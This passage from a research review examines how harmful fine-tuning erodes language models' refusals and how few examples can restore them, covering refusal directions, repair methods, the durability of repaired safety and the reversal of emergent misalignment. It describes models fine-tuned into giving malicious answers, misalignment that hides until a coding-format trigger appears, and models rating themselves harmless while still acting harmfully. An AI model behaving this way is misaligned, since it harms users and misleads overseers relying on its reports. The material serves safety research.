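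Low-rank gradients shared by many refusals are expected on either reading. The wording of repaired answers is a little more informative. Zhang and colleagues print one request about explosives with the answers of three versions of Llama 3.1. The original refuses, then explains the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model refuses in two short sentences, the second being "Please follow safety guidelines." The single training example ended with "Please follow security guidelines." In this case, the model picked up the example's way of refusing instead of returning to its old one, as expected on the second reading, although an old mechanism could still have decided when to refuse.

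*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) applies the first view to models later trained to reason, and proposes a method for reactivating their old safety behaviour. It reports that the method doesn't cause over-refusal and also works on models with 32 billion parameters. But reactivating old safety behaviour and quickly learning it anew look the same from outside, so models that never had safety training provide better evidence.

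Much of that evidence uses the refusal direction. Researchers compute it by subtracting a model's average internal activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

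Base models have a similar refusal direction. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations raised the rate above 88%, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In two of the three, removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models.

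A base model may already have learned to refuse. The pretraining data for the two newer ones, from the Qwen and Gemma families, may have included chatbot refusals. The third, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT but also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were often blunt or claimed not to understand the request, and removing the direction didn't stop them. The tests also counted refusals by their opening phrases, and small changes to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour a lot. The 48% is therefore only a rough guide, but it is far from zero.

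Base models can also learn to refuse from a small amount of training data. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four base models on answers without the users' requests. The training data combined 1,000 ordinary answers with 100, 200 or 500 refusals that explained the rule behind them. Although no example showed which requests to refuse, the models refused unsafe requests from four benchmarks at rates approaching those of models trained on requests paired with answers. They did not wrongly refuse harmless requests substantially more often.

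This training took roughly 170 to 240 steps, many more than the ten in Zhang and colleagues' repair. The difference doesn't clearly support the first reading, because the base models were also learning to hold a conversation, and An and colleagues didn't search for the smallest number of refusals that would work. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and put four sample answers, one of them a refusal, into the prompt. The base models scored about as well on safety as when the prompt also included the requests those answers responded to. If one refusal in a prompt can have that effect, a base model probably doesn't need extensive training to refuse.

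Safety behavior learned this quickly may also be shallow. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten safety examples made reasoning models about as safe as 1,000 did, and calls the result surface-level safety. The models kept repeating fixed phrases from the training data. When all ten examples were harmful requests, the models also refused many harmless ones.

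Together, these results favour the second reading, at least for most of the recovery. They don't exclude the first, because an eroded model could still learn to refuse faster than a base model, and none of these studies gave both the same repair training.

### How far harmful fine-tuning moves the refusal directions

Looking inside an eroded model might seem a better way to choose between the readings. *RefusalGuard* does this for Llama 3.1 8B. It describes refusal with a small set of directions instead of one, and tracks four quantities as fine-tuning proceeds:

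- Alignment is how closely the model's activations on harmful requests point into the space of the original refusal directions.
- Magnitude is how strongly those activations register along the original directions, relative to the start.
- Drift is how far newly estimated refusal directions have turned away from the original ones.
- Interference is the share of each fine-tuning update that falls within the refusal space.

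If B₀ and B_t hold the k refusal directions before and during fine-tuning, then

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖

where this norm is the sum of the singular values. Drift is 0 if the directions still cover the same space and 1 if the two spaces are at right angles.

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Magnitude | Drift | Interference | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7 |
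| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41 |

A drift of 0.31 corresponds to a turn of about 46 degrees. In the original model, harmful requests activated four refusal directions almost equally, but after fine-tuning one of them accounted for 46% of the total activation. The changes were largest at layer 16, one of the five layers measured. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that harmful fine-tuning on code turned directions related to harmfulness by a similar amount, 54.4 degrees on average.

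These changes are probably a cause of the erosion, not just a symptom. The *RefusalGuard* training method penalises movement inside the refusal space but not elsewhere. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting cut the final drift from 0.31 to 0.05 and the attack success rate from 41% to 7%, while a measure of usefulness fell only from 0.781 to 0.749.

The measurements can't show that harmful fine-tuning removed part of the refusal mechanism. The final figures in the table match those the paper gives for standard representation fine-tuning, which freezes all of the model's own weights and trains small added modules that edit the activations. Everything that safety training stored in the weights was therefore still there, and deleting the modules would have restored the original model exactly. Refusal was only suppressed, yet the refusal directions appeared to turn by 46 degrees.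 A turn of that size after ordinary fine-tuning could equally mean removal or suppression.

A useful follow-up would be to repair such a model by training it on a few refusals, then estimate the directions again. If the directions returned to their original position, the old mechanism would probably have come back. If the model refused again but the directions stayed where they were, it would more likely have learned a new way to refuse.

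### Copying the direction from the original model

Chhabra and colleagues call their training-free repair SPECTRA. They estimate the refusal direction r of the original model from 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, then use it to change weight matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W_new = W + α r rᵀΠW

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh. The edit therefore amplifies any signal already present along the original refusal direction r. Harmless requests should produce little of that signal, so the edit should barely change the layer's output on them.

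They tested this on five public models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Four of the five initially answered at most 1% of plain harmful requests, so the clearest results come from GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | Requests from the model's own field, before | After |
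|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31 | 6 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 | 43 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 | 47 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 | 1 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

False refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The repair works very well on Gemma but much less well on the Llama models for law and finance. One direction may not be enough to restore every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles.

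Chhabra and colleagues also tried the eroded model's own refusal direction, using a simpler version of the edit on the medical Llama. The original model's direction cut GCG's success from 31% to 4%, but the eroded model's direction cut it only to 25%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on information from outside the eroded model. The eroded model may still have had that information, because the procedure had picked its direction at a different token position. At the last token of the prompt, the original direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better.

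On harmful requests, the medical model's signal along the original refusal direction was still about three-quarters as strong as the original model's. The edit amplifies this signal, so some of it has to survive fine-tuning. But this model refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so the result is weak evidence about models that answer 95% of them. Base models also have a usable refusal direction, so part of the surviving signal may come from pretraining.

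In general, a repair that copies something from the original model can't show that the fine-tuned model still had it. Copying back all the original weights would fully restore refusals even if fine-tuning had erased them completely. Copying one direction transfers much less, but the same objection applies.

It applies less to refusals written by the original model, since a sentence or two can hardly contain a whole policy on what to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals by other models worked about as well, but their search for examples still relied on comparisons with the original model. Even if an example had no connection to the original model, the second reading would still be possible, because the ability to generalise from the example could come from pretraining.

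The best available test of copied directions used base models, which had never had the chat model's safety training. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made them refuse most harmful requests. Copying a direction can therefore work even when there was no earlier safety training to survive.

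## When safety returns only in part or does not last

The one-example repair worked on every model that Zhang and colleagues tried, but other repairs have recovered much less safety. The broadest comparison is *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, by a different team, Rui Zhang and eight others. They removed safety from models with six fine-tuning methods, then tried to restore it with the same six. Many combinations restored only part of the lost safety, and a few made the models less safe.

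### Six methods for removing and restoring safety

Four of the methods are supervised, so they raise the probability of a given answer. They are LoRA; QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with compressed weights; AdaLoRA, which gives more capacity to the weight matrices that matter most; and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. The other two, DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike DPO, ORPO also includes the supervised loss on the preferred answer, so it trains the model to write that answer as well as to favour it over the rejected one.

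To erode the safety training, Rui Zhang's team took 390 harmful questions in 13 categories from an earlier study and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The preference methods treated the harmful answer as preferred. To repair the safety training, the team sampled 500 examples from hh-rlhf and 950 from safe-rlhf (50 from each category of harm), both public preference datasets. Every run lasted five epochs and trained a small adapter, which the team then merged into the model.

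The unsafety score is the share of 1,900 test questions that a model answers unsafely. Three models (Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini) judged each response by majority vote. They agreed with human labels on 84% of 200 responses. The table shows the scores of the two models that the team later repaired.

| Model | Original | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
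| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

With hh-rlhf, the four supervised methods lowered Llama's score by at most 0.20 after LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA had eroded its safety. A full return to 0.35 would have required drops of 0.33 to 0.41, so these repairs recovered at most 50% to 60% of the lost safety. The larger safe-rlhf sample worked better. DPO restored the most safety overall, but not in models eroded with LoRA or QLoRA.

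DPO also noticeably reduced Llama's general ability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks, while Gemma's stayed about the same. Llama's average also fell, from 77.5 to 55.8, when the team used LoRA and hh-rlhf to repair a model eroded with IA3. Some of this loss may come from formatting. After erosion with LoRA, more than a fifth of Llama's answers on one benchmark did not follow the required format, which led to scoring errors. Large repair sets may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues found that adding safety examples beyond the first brought little extra safety and noticeably reduced performance on the fine-tuned task.

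The repairs that backfired involved models that had lost little safety. Repair sometimes made Llama less safe after erosion with IA3 or DPO. It also sometimes made Gemma less safe when the repair used LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO after an erosion that had barely worked. The repair data probably explain this. A preferred answer in these datasets only has to be safer than the rejected one, so it may discuss a harmful request instead of refusing it. Training on such answers could make a model refuse less often if it already refuses harmful requests.

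### Suppressed or overwritten?

Rui Zhang's team also decoded Gemma 2's internal state after each layer, using a question about choking someone. In the original model, words such as "sorry" and "apologize" appeared from layer 27 through the last layer, 42. After LoRA, the pattern was much the same. After DPO, hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced the apologies. After ORPO, words for strangling and for the means of doing it appeared from layer 30 onwards. The team concludes that ORPO completely overwrote the safety guardrails, whereas the other methods left some tendency to refuse.

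This is weak evidence for a division into suppressed and overwritten safety, because it comes from one question and the methods had weakened Gemma's safety by very different amounts. The LoRA version scored only 0.09, meaning it still refused almost everything, so refusal words would be expected to remain. Llama would allow a fairer comparison, since LoRA and ORPO did about equal damage to it (0.74 and 0.76).

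The repair results for Llama don't fit the division between overwriting and suppression either. If ORPO had overwritten what LoRA only suppressed, the damage from ORPO should have been harder to repair. But the methods other than DPO reduced the score by similar amounts whether ORPO or LoRA had eroded the model, and DPO did worse on the models eroded with LoRA.

The word "overwritten" is also misleading, because ORPO froze the original weights and trained only an adapter with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. As in the *RefusalGuard* experiment, everything that safety training had stored was therefore still there before the merge, even though harmful words dominated the late layers. The decoding does show that ORPO changed the computation more thoroughly than the other methods. This seems to be because of its loss rather than the number of weights it could change, since ordinary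 supervised training of all Gemma's weights reached only 0.51.

### Why hundreds of examples did less than one

In one study, a single refusal example brought Llama 3.1 down from 95.5% to 0%, but in another, hundreds of examples left the model well short of its original safety. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | One-example repair | Six-method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repair data | One carefully chosen refusal | 500 or 950 sampled preference pairs |
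| Training | Supervised, 10 epochs | Six methods, 5 epochs |
| Test | 330 requests | 1,900 requests |
| Judge | One classifier of harmful content | Majority of three models |
| Original Llama 3.1 | 1.5% unsafe | 35% unsafe |

The test and the judges explain some of the gap. The 1,900 questions include requests for legal, financial and health advice, many of which the original Llama presumably answered, so even a perfect repair would leave such a model at 35%. But this can't explain why the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.54, since the original model's score shows that a much larger drop was possible.

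The repair target probably matters more. Rui Zhang's team used ORPO both to erode Llama's safety training and to repair it, changing only the repair data. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with hh-rlhf. It fell much further with safe-rlhf, and furthest when the team reused the 390 erosion questions with refusals as the preferred answers. That last repair had an unfair advantage because it covered exactly the questions used for the erosion. But the one-example repair did not need such a match, so clear refusals may explain most of the difference.

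The source of the data can't be the whole explanation, because one of the single examples that repaired Llama in the other study came from the same HH dataset. But a search had selected that example, while the 500 were a random sample within each category. The loss function also matters, since DPO did better than supervised training on the same questions. A simple way to separate these factors would be to train the six-method study's eroded models on the one chosen refusal and score them with the same three judges.

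Re-alignment cost depends on the repair recipe as well as the model. If the threshold is Llama's original level of safety, re-alignment could take one example with a good refusal, but more than 500 examples with answers from hh-rlhf. A high re-alignment cost measured with only one recipe is poor evidence that safety training is gone.

At least in this study, much of the safety recovered through repair appears to be newly learned. The original models were weak in different categories of harm, but after repair their remaining weaknesses depended mainly on the repair dataset and little on the model or the method. If repair had reactivated each model's old safety training, the model should have regained its old strengths and weaknesses.

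Repeating the original safety procedure doesn't guarantee a full recovery either. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, includes a small test of three procedures, each applied again after harmless fine-tuning. They recovered 86%, 81% and 60% of the original safety level. The procedures that had best withstood the fine-tuning recovered the most, but they may simply have had less to regain.

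### The pull back towards pretraining

A different explanation for why safety is easier to lose than to restore is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. It consists of resistance, which means that a pretrained model is hard to move away from its original behaviour, and rebound, which means that the farther a model has moved from that behaviour, the faster it returns.

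Their theory relies on the fact that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a little new data. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

As a model is fine-tuned on new data, its fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. Since pretraining data can outnumber alignment data by orders of magnitude, even a little fine-tuning should damage alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

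The theorem is less convincing than the comparison. It treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but the new data come last and have far more influence than their share of the total. It also assumes that all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. Finally, the paper interprets the rise in γ as a loss, even though it defines γ as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher γ means better compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that new data improve the fit to the alignment set.

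The experiments by Ji and colleagues are better evidence. To test resistance, they fine-tuned three base models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions) and some tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B on safety data).

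There may be reasons other than a pull towards pretraining. The later version passed through the earlier state during training, so going back may be relearning, which usually takes less training than learning something the first time. The two sets of answers may also differ in how predictable they are, which affects the loss whichever direction the model is trained in.

In a test of rebound, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline slowed after the initial fall. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews were used instead of safe and unsafe answers. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based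 Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.

Elasticity also works in the other direction. When Ji and colleagues trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models rebounded from the negative training. A model that harmful fine-tuning has pushed beyond its pretrained behaviour should therefore be easy to bring part of the way back. The base version of Llama 2 7B answered 68.6% of one list of harmful requests, and harmful fine-tuning raised the chat version's rate to 95.2%. Elasticity should help a repair until the rate falls to about 69%, then work against it. Yet training on a single general refusal cut the rate to 0% in ten steps. Elasticity may help explain why models lose safety so easily, but it doesn't explain why restoring it sometimes takes so little training.

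### Whether repaired safety lasts

A repaired model may be fine-tuned again, so it matters whether the safety added by a repair is as durable as the original. The most closely related large set of figures comes from Guo and colleagues. Their models with extra safety training all started at an attack success rate of 0%, and the entries show the rate after harmless fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Model and harmless fine-tuning | No supplement | 256 safety examples | About 10,000 |
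|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 Dolly examples | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama, 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, 100 Dolly examples | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen, 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 9.1 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

The small supplement left the model less safe than no supplement in five of the six rows. The clearest case is Llama after LoRA training on 100 examples, which kept its refusals without the supplement but lost about a quarter of them with it. The large supplement helped in four rows, mostly by a little. These models had not been repaired, since they had never lost their safety, but a repair usually adds safety in the same way and with even fewer examples.

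*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar weakness in safety that fine-tuning had added to Llama 3 8B. LoRA training on 400 conversations removed that safety, even when all the conversations were harmless. But when at least 20% were harmful, the original safety training of Llama 3 8B Instruct was no more resistant, and one of the models with added safety was slightly less harmful than the Instruct model.

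One reason for the fragility may be that added refusals are so alike. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how fine-tuning changes s, the probability that a model answers safely. Let a_i be the probability of token i coming next in an answer that turns out safe, u_i the same for an unsafe answer, and p_i its probability in the training data. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, the change in s at each step is proportional to

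s(1 − s) · [Σ(a_i − u_i)p_i − sΣa_i² + (1 − s)Σu_i²]

The first sum is the push from the training data. The other two are a rebound that depends only on the model's current state. If every refusal opens with the same word, Σa_i² is 1 at that position, but with ten equally likely openings it is 0.1. For a model that is safe 90% of the time, the term working against safety is then 0.9 with a single opening and 0.09 with ten.

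Huang and colleagues gave base models safety training with four levels of variety, from one fixed refusal to answers in many styles. The models started from the same safety rate, but those with less varied training lost their safety faster, whether the later fine-tuning data were harmful or harmless. A repair with one fixed refusal has about as little variety as possible, so it may be among the least durable. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because their experiments end with the repair.

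The same study contains good evidence that old safety training can survive erosion. Huang and colleagues trained base models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe answers until their safety rates were back near the starting level, and then on safe answers again. Models with a longer first round regained safety faster, although all the models began the last round at about the same safety rate. Elasticity can't explain this, because it should pull models with the same safety rate about equally. But the first and last rounds used similar data, so the models may have retained the style of those answers more than a general policy of refusing.

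If models relearn behaviour faster than they first learned it, the same should hold for harmful behaviour. A model that has lost its refusals once could then lose them faster after a repair. Huang and colleagues found faster relapses in models with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad data. For ordinary refusals, nobody seems to have directly compared how quickly models lose them the first and second times.

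Rui Zhang's team put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of erosion and repair with ORPO. When they used safe-rlhf for the repairs, the unsafety score after each repair gradually rose over the rounds, while the score after each erosion gradually fell. General ability declined modestly. The scores drifted the same way when they used the 390 erosion questions for both stages. With hh-rlhf, the first repair lowered the score a little, but it later settled at about 0.77, and neither erosion nor repair changed it much.

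The upward drift means a fixed repair recipe worked less well each time, so the re-alignment cost for a fixed threshold would probably rise from round to round. The downward drift is harder to interpret. Each repair may have left some lasting protection, or the model may have become worse at writing usable harmful answers as its general ability declined. The scores also come from the end of each stage, and a model could lose its refusals in fewer steps and still finish with a lower score. Testing whether repaired safety is more fragile would require starting an original and a repaired model at the same refusal rate and counting the steps each takes to fall to the same lower rate.

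## Re-aligning models that became broadly misaligned

Besides weakening a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make the model broadly misaligned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure solutions, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Re-aligning such a model means training it until the malicious answers stop, and the first experiments suggested that this takes very little data.

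### Harmful answers to harmless questions

A model that has lost its refusals will help someone who asks for something harmful, but an emergently misaligned model can do harm even when nobody asks for it. In one example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, and GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank.

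Broad misalignment and loss of refusals can occur separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average increase was largest in Ministral 3 14B, at 0.565. Yet the models' refusal rates changed by only −6.3 to +3.8 percentage points on average.

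A model can respond differently to harmful requests even when its refusal rate changes little. Ministral's score for dangerous content rose by 0.643, although its refusal rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points. About half of the test prompts cover topics like factual accuracy, where models seldom refuse, so refusals of harmful prompts may have fallen by about 13 points. That drop is still too small to explain the increase, so many of the new harmful answers probably replaced safe answers rather than refusals.

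Emergent misalignment doesn't require the loss of safety training either. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Re-alignment may therefore restore ordinary decent behaviour that doesn't come from safety training. Forgetting safety training could still play some part. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between their safety scores. This is compatible with a partial return to pretrained behaviour, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

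Wang's team explains this differently. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less so. Adding it also reduced the original model's error on the bad-advice datasets, before any fine-tuning. Gradient descent can therefore fit narrow bad data partly by strengthening a generally badly behaved character that the model learned in pretraining. If so, a little good data might be enough to weaken it.

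### Re-alignment in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on correct answers in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. The paper counts the 35 steps as 120 examples, but 35 batches of four make 140.

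The repair used only about 2% as many examples as the insecure-code training. But the model may have become misaligned well before it had seen all 6,000 examples, so re-alignment wasn't necessarily fifty times easier than misalignment. A fair comparison would count the steps needed to reach a fixed level of misalignment and the steps needed to bring the model back to a fixed lower level.

The re-alignment cost also depends on what counts as misaligned. The main test uses 44 questions and counts only answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Wang's team also tracked a wider set of bad behaviours during training on secure code. All of them declined, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not returned to their baseline after 180. The same model therefore has a re-alignment cost of 35 steps on one test and more than 180 on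 another.

Many studies use an even narrower test, with eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to these questions 0% of the time on average, although their discrimination scores had risen by 0.18. Someone using only these questions would conclude that the models need no re-alignment. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

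### Does the repair data have to match the damage?

Wang's model was less likely to write insecure code after the repair with secure code than after the repair with health advice. The toxic persona feature also weakened during training on health advice but didn't return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same domain may reverse the original fine-tuning, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its generalisation. A model repaired with data from another domain would then stop giving malicious answers to everyday questions but keep some of its tendency to write insecure code.

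The explanation is plausible, but the difference in code quality is weak evidence for it. Training on secure code teaches a model to write secure code, whatever it learned before, so the repaired model could have learned a new habit without losing the old one. A useful control would be to train the original GPT-4o for the same 35 steps. If its code also became more secure, some of the advantage of same-domain repair would come from ordinary learning.

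Matching the repair data to the data that misaligned the model seems to matter little for everyday questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve datasets from three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each dataset had good and bad answers to the same prompts. They misaligned three open models on the bad answers from each dataset, then repaired every misaligned model with the good answers from each of the twelve. Most repairs brought misalignment close to zero on 240 test prompts, whichever dataset had caused it. The misalignment had spread less evenly than the repairs, and was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on.

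Each repair used 4,100 examples, as many as the misalignment training, or about 257 steps in batches of sixteen. With that much data, a repair that needs 50 steps looks the same as one that needs 250, so repair data on the same subject as the misalignment training could still work in fewer steps. The test prompts also cover 29 subjects, so the average can't show whether a model that learned to give bad medical advice still gives it after a repair with sports data.

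In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment remains after a repair with data from another domain. They misaligned GPT-4o with insecure code, then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples with helpful, harmless answers. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. The rate was about ten times higher when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

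Despite the tenfold difference, the rate with the coding instruction was only 0.41%, or about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, most of them to two of the eight questions. The finding is more convincing because it recurs in other experiments. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but did give some with the coding instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some with the instruction after about 43,000 chat examples, and repairing GPT-4o with Alpaca prompts instead of Anthropic's gave a similar result.

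A related experiment shows that harmless data can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions and 25% of the time with the coding instruction. The chat examples had taught it to behave well in ordinary conversation but had changed its behaviour little in contexts that looked like code. The 0.41% left after the repair is far below that 25%, which suggests that the repair's 10,000 chat examples removed or suppressed most of the bad behaviour in coding contexts too.

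Dubiński's team didn't try a repair with secure code, which would be the natural test of Wang's suggestion. If same-domain data reverses the original training, the coding instruction should have no effect after the repair. That result would be better evidence of a reversal than the quality of the model's code, because secure code contains no answers to the eight questions.

### Repairing with as much good data as bad

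In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found re-alignment much less complete. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained each misaligned model for three epochs on the same amount of correct data from the same domain. With their batch sizes, that comes to about 200 steps for trivia and 18,000 for code.

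To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten responses to each and kept only the most harmful one. The table shows the average scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful).

| Model | Original | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
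| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

None of the six repaired models returned to its original score. The full-sized GPT-4.1 came closest, recovering about 85% of the loss after trivia and 71% after code. The mini model recovered only about 15% after trivia, and the nano model didn't improve at all after code.

This result contrasts sharply with Wang's 35 steps, but the two tests measure different things. Many of the 320 prompts openly ask for something harmful, such as how to forge a diploma, and keeping the worst of ten responses makes the test much stricter. Some of the remaining harm could therefore come from an ordinary loss of refusals, which fine-tuning can cause even on harmless data such as the correct trivia answers. Vaugrante and colleagues didn't train an original model on the correct answers alone, so it isn't possible to separate misalignment that survived the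 repair from a loss of refusals that the repair caused.

The models' self-reports recovered further than their behaviour. Given a choice between a harmless and a harmful course of action in hypothetical situations, the trivia models chose the harmful one 92% of the time after misalignment and 9% after re-alignment, averaged over the three sizes. The original models never chose it. The trivia models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

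Vaugrante's team proposes asking models about their own safety as an additional check, since the models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behaviour. Judging a repair this way would be risky, though, because the small models described themselves as mostly harmless while still giving many harmful responses. A re-alignment cost based on self-reports would therefore be too low.

### Forty examples, and much longer answers

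A model that moves so easily from good to bad and back might do so repeatedly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 personal finance questions. Each question had a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer that GPT-4o wrote for the experiment. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They also ran a second cycle in the order safe, risky, safe.

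They used LoRA to train either a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest change LoRA can make, or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At intervals during training, they sampled 50 answers to each of the usual eight questions. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

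At first, re-alignment seemed to take even less training than in Wang's experiment. Misalignment rose sharply during the first risky phase and dropped within 40 safe examples, or five training steps. (The paper gives a batch size of two, but 40 examples in five steps means eight per step.) The repaired model also seemed to have become resistant, because it stayed aligned during a second round of training on the risky answers. The results were similar with both versions of LoRA.

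Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with a new version of the safe data in which each answer was about as long as its risky counterpart. This time the repaired model became misaligned again when they retrained it on the risky answers. The earlier resistance had come from the difference in length, or from something that changed along with it.

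The paper is less clear about how controlling for length affected the 40-example repair. The abstract says the rapid re-alignment was "largely disappearing" under this control. But the results section reports only that a repaired model could become misaligned again, and the caption to the graph of the length-matched data still describes re-alignment happening soon. The discussion says that length largely explained the almost immediate re-alignment, but also that the models still went through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment after the correction. The paper gives no new count, so the length-matched repair might have taken 40 examples or several hundred. The safest conclusion is that the lasting resistance was an artefact and that the original count of 40 is unreliable.

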